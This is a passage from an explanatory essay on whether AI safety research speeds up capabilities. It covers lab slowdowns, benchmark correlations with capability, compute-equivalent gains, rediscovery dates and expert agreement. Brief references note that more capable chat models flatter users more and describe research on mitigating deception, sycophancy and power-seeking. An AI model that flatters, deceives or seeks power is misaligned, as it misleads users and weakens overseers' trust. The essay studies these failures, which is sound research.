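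The 14-day rule comes closer than the pauses to differential progress. Safety researchers could presumably use the new model at once, which would give them a two-week start. If the company trained such a model every three months, safety researchers would have the newest one to themselves about 15 percent of the time. The effect depends on how the company classifies research that serves both safety and capabilities. A project like InstructGPT could start on the first day if it were classified as safety work, but only on the fifteenth if it were classified as capabilities work, so people who wanted to do it would have a reason to call it safety work.

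### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic warned in June that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing, Dawn reported. This is the replaceability argument applied to pausing. If rivals soon reach the same point anyway, a company that stops for a month delays powerful AI by much less than a month.

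Many AI workers wanted a way to slow down together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement included senior executives by 29 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that progress might soon have to slow, and a belief that no laboratory could slow down alone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by late November more than two dozen sources were warning of a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it.

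OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for the other. A company can accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than an open-ended pause, and a delay that prevents another break-in is useful even if no rival copies it. Such delays can make a company's own training safer, but they are unlikely to produce the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

To coordinate, companies would need a limit that they could all check. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies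 rarely share these figures, which can help competitors judge how far ahead a company is, so both gave up a little secrecy to help companies coordinate. However, pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable.

Some critics doubt that the companies should be setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. An agreed limit can benefit the leader, because it may stop others from catching up. A delay that only the leader accepts helps others catch up, so Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essays. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's statement that it would otherwise have started training six weeks earlier.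 Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which might let them check such statements in future.

### Has anyone turned down a safety project?

There is no well-documented public case of a leading AI company naming a safety project and saying that it declined or withheld the project because of its capabilities externality. The closest cases differ from this in important ways:

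| Organisation | What it held back | How the case differs |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, from 2018 | Most of its research results | It did the research, and withheld results by default without naming one that it had found to be dangerous |
| Conjecture, from 2022 | Projects it classed as secret or private | It published the rule but not a list of the projects |
| Anthropic, 2022 to 2023 | The public release of Claude | It built the model and used it for safety research |
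| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Some training of new models | They paused capability work because it was unsafe |

ARC Evals, a nonprofit evaluator, withheld details of its agents in 2023 but published the main results. MIRI also did a safety check before publishing logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

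The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has turned down a safety project because it might advance capabilities. A researcher who drops an idea over this concern has a good reason not to describe it, and may never record the decision. But companies could report how many safety projects they had reviewed for this risk and how many they had delayed or dropped, and let an outside evaluator confirm the numbers, without revealing the ideas.

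## What kinds of evidence can settle a dispute

Even if companies reported how many safety projects they had dropped over this concern, an outside evaluator would still need a way to tell whether they were right to drop them. The evaluator could compare test scores, find out how soon other groups made the same discovery, or ask experts. None of these methods tests all four premises of the externality objection: that the work improves capabilities or draws in investment, that others would not have done it soon, that faster progress does harm, and that the harm exceeds the safety benefit.

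### Correlations between benchmarks

The cheapest evidence comes from scores that models already have. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used such scores to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as progress in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including maths problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the columns so that each had the same average and spread.
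2. They calculated the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's total on this combination is its capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the older and smaller Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

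The capability score alone accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' results, and 78.3 percent in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not yet had chat training.

For comparison, students' scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. These are some of their results for chat models, scored so that higher always means safer:

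| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (a test used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
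| RMS calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

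The way a benchmark calculates its score can decide which half it belongs to. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while RMS calibration error, which measures much the same thing, correlated at only 20.1 percent. For a model that always claims the same confidence, and where lower is better:

**Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)**

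Only the first part of the Brier score, where lower is better, measures calibration. A model that is right half the time but assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Removing its overconfidence lowers the score to 0.25. A more knowledgeable model that is right 80 percent of the time but assigns 100 percent confidence to every answer scores 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. This model is as overconfident as the first one was originally, yet it scores better than the first one does when perfectly calibrated.

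### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation across models cannot show how a particular method changes a particular model. The 26 models differed in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could have affected both scores. The negative result for sycophancy shows that more capable chat models flattered their users more, but not that reducing a model's flattery makes it less capable. Reducing flattery might well make the model more useful. On the weapons benchmark, a model that knew nothing would get an excellent score, so a researcher who improves that score still has to check what else the model has forgotten.

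Ren and colleagues recognised part of this problem, accepting that the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But they argued that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early research on recognising damaged images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason for the field to target other benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether any particular project had a capabilities externality.

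The sample is also small. With 26 models, the measured correlation of 28.5 percent for one test of social bias is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −12 to 61 percent. Several of the models came from the same families, which makes the uncertainty even larger.

Later work has used similar scores for other purposes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a first principal component could help predict agents' performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis that also found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models. Relying on a single capability score is therefore a problem, because a method that improved only programming might barely change the score,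 although programming is one of the abilities that matter most for automating AI research.

### Testing the method itself

Better evidence for premise 1 comes from testing one model with and without the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did roughly this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI systems invent training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the models' general capability. A critic could still ask whether customers would find the corrected models more attractive, but the comparison at least concerns the methods rather than differences among many unrelated models.

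Such tests are hard to compare with one another, because five points on a maths exam and five points on a reading test are different things. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the 2023 survey that covered process supervision, converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

**compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to reach the improved score without the method / compute actually used to train the model**

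Google's PaLM models show how this works. They all trained on the same amount of text, so the version with 540 billion parameters took about nine times as much computing as the one with 62 billion. On grade-school maths problems, the smaller model with chain of thought easily beat the larger one without it, so chain of thought did more for the smaller model than nine times the training compute would have done. These are some of the survey's estimates:

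| Method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two other benchmarks |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on maths, facts and dates, none on translation |
| Training to use a web browser | About 13 on questions that need long answers |
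| Process supervision | About 8 on a maths benchmark |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on maths |
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many standard tests |

The figures are multiples of training compute, so process supervision improved performance as much as using eight times the training compute would have. Most of the methods that involved further training used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. Many groups would therefore have enough compute to try them, which is some evidence about premise 2 as well.

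The survey took its data from other people's papers rather than new experiments, and it expresses little confidence in any single estimate. It also found smaller gains from chain of thought on some newer models. Its biggest weakness is in the last row, where a critic of RLHF can cite 3,900 and a defender can cite zero for the same model. More training compute improves a model at nearly everything, but a technique may improve it at only one thing.

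The choice of measure matters just as much for recent systems, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any available measure can show *how much* better one model is than another. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability or almost none. Converting scores into compute does not remove this doubt, because compute is not the same as capability either, but it does give people who disagree a unit they can both calculate.

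### From a gain to a number of months

Converting a compute-equivalent gain into an acceleration requires knowing how fast methods are improving anyway. Ho and colleagues combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They used families of models trained in the same way at different sizes to estimate how much extra compute increases capability. They attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms, counting better data as part of these. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

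Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. He added that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models used. If Ho and colleagues' data similarly overestimate compute for the newest models, the true rate is higher than sixfold.

Gains of this kind multiply, so two years at the sixfold rate make training 36 times as efficient. The conversion therefore uses logarithms:

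**months of progress = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly improvement)**

Suppose a safety project finds a method with a fivefold gain. Then 12 × ln 5 / ln 6 = 10.8, or about 11 months of progress. If others would have found the same method six months later, the project puts the field 11 months ahead, but the lead lasts only those six months. After that, everyone is where they would have been anyway. The effect on the arrival of powerful AI depends on how much progress the field still needed when the project succeeded:

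| Progress still needed | Arrival with the project | Arrival without it | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | At once | After 3 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | At once | After 6 months | 6 months |
| 14 months | After 3 months | After 6 months | 3 months |
| 24 months | After 13 months | After 13 months | None |

So a fivefold gain, which sounds enormous, brings powerful AI forward by at most six months here, and not at all if powerful AI was still more than 17 months of progress away. This rests on some strong assumptions:

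- The gain applies to every ability that matters, and not only to the benchmark on which somebody measured it.
- It comes on top of the usual sixfold progress and is equally large in the biggest models.
- All the leading developers adopt it immediately.
- The amount of computing power stays the same.
- The temporary lead does not attract investment or help anybody make the next discovery sooner.

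Computing power has in fact been growing quickly. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better algorithms supplied a little over half of the yearly growth in capability, and more compute supplied the rest. Measured against progress from both sources, a fivefold gain equals about six months of progress instead of 11. Habryka would reject the last assumption, because he thought the main harm of RLHF came from the money and competition that followed ChatGPT.

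The assumption about size is doubtful too. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the example of a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. He supposes, with made-up numbers, that it is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in a very large one. At the sixfold rate, the same idea would be worth 19 days in the small run and more than nine months in the large one. A university group that tests a method on small models may not be able to tell which figure applies.

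### How uncertain the yearly rate is

Ho and colleagues stress that their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, partly because they had suitable data for only three families of models, all from Meta. Other estimates differ as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that later developers catch up at a rate of 16 to 60 times a year, compared with about three times in an older estimate that it cites. One reply objected that the high figure comes largely from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

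In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the publicly known methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The study covered only the first stage of training, though, and Patel and Han think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, which experiments on small models cannot measure.

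An interpretability finding that inspires a new model design, as induction heads helped to inspire H3, affects the part of progress that Patel and Han found to be smaller. But averages can mislead, because a few designs may account for most of the gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the transformer was a huge improvement on the design it replaced, and that the improvement grows with scale.

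The rate may not be constant either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute may explain some of this, but a rate from 2025 may not apply to a project in 2026.

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a fivefold gain is equivalent to between five months of progress (at sixtyfold a year) and about two and a half years (at the rate implied by Patel and Han). The difference matters less in the example above, because if others would have found the method after six months, the acceleration cannot exceed six months at either rate. Better evidence about how soon others would have found a method would therefore often be more useful than a better benchmark.

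### Rediscovery, citations and money

The best evidence that a discovery was replaceable is that several groups made it independently, as GPT-3's early users did with chain of thought. The dates give a rough idea of how much later the discovery would have come without the first group. But groups that publish in the same month may not be independent, since they may have heard the same talk or hired from the same team. Companies may also have used a method privately for a year before anyone else described it.

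Nobody has a reason to rediscover a method that is already public, so the absence of a second discovery doesn't show that others would not have found it. This is why the argument over RLHF is so hard to settle. A result kept private would make a cleaner test. A research group could deposit a dated description with a trusted outsider and wait to see when somebody else published the same idea. Groups such as MIRI and Conjecture could have collected useful evidence this way with little effort, although the ideas a group chooses to hide may not be typical.

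The narrow gap between leading companies also suggests that most methods are replaceable. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data lay within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were probably a few months apart. If so, no company can have depended for long on a method its rivals lacked. But the companies may be close because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. In that case, keeping a method secret could have delayed the others by much more than a few months.

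Citations and researchers' own accounts can show that one piece of work influenced another, but they are much less informative about how much. H3's developers credited induction heads, for example, but that does not show whether they would have designed something similar anyway, and they may not know themselves. Researchers also cite some work out of courtesy, and companies that no longer publish their methods provide no citations for them.

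Access to private records helps only to a limited extent. METR had such access when it studied Anthropic and was measuring acceleration as it happened, but it was still unsure how to interpret much of what it saw. Determining how a 2017 paper affected the whole field is harder.

Investment after a release bears on the other half of premise 1, but even a large, obvious increase is hard to attribute to the release. In an invented example, spending on AI grows from $100 billion to $130 billion, and then reaches $190 billion in the year after a popular product comes out. Another year of 30 percent growth would have brought it to $169 billion, so only $21 billion needs a special explanation. The product may explain it, but so may better chips or whatever rivals released that year. Even knowing how much investment a product caused would not be enough, since Christiano and Habryka could accept similar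 figures for the extra investment due to ChatGPT and still disagree by a factor of several about the acceleration.

### How far experts agree

Premises 3 and 4 depend on forecasts and on comparisons between unlike things, so people mostly rely on expert judgement. Cotra surveyed senior people about a single funding plan and found that a large majority favoured it. A newer experiment gives some indication of how much safety researchers agree when they judge many projects and have not read the same summary of the arguments.

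In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four people judging each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked how often one person's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair.

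People's judgements matched 53 percent of the time before discussion and 49 percent afterwards, while chance would give 50 percent. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that people made with strong confidence after discussion, which matched 68 percent of the time. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

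The final benchmark deliberately includes only easy cases, 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Agreement on those pairs was about 77 percent, or 83 percent by a more common measure that covers only 50 of them. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time.

Low agreement does not make the judgements worthless. If each pair has a right answer, and each person finds it with probability *a* and makes independent mistakes, then:

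**chance that two people agree = a² + (1 − a)²**

Agreement of 53 percent corresponds to people who are each right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 68 percent to people who are each right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote of nine people from the first group would be right about 77 percent of the time. So a panel can be quite useful even when its members seem to disagree almost at random, as long as their mistakes are independent.

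The researchers in the experiment had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that they had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A funder or a company could take much longer. But the researchers only had to say which proposal was better. To apply the externality objection, they would also have to predict what other people would do with the results and how much harm would follow. Nobody has tested whether experts can do that.

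Experts can make their disagreements easier to resolve by estimating each premise separately, because an experiment that would change one expert's mind may be irrelevant to another.

| Premise | Best available evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The work improves capabilities | Tests of the same models with and without the method, at several sizes | The result depends on which abilities people measure, and may not hold for the largest models |
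| 1. The work draws in investment | Spending compared with its earlier trend, and investors' stated reasons | Nobody can observe the same year without the release |
| 2. Others would not have done it soon | Dates of independent discoveries | Publication removes the reason to rediscover a method, and companies keep their own dates private |
| 3. Faster progress does harm | Forecasts from people who explain their reasoning | Nobody can check the most important forecasts in time, and people also disagree about values |
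| 4. The harm exceeds the safety benefit | Separate estimates from several experts, revised after discussion | There is no agreed unit, and experts often disagree about which safety research is worth doing |
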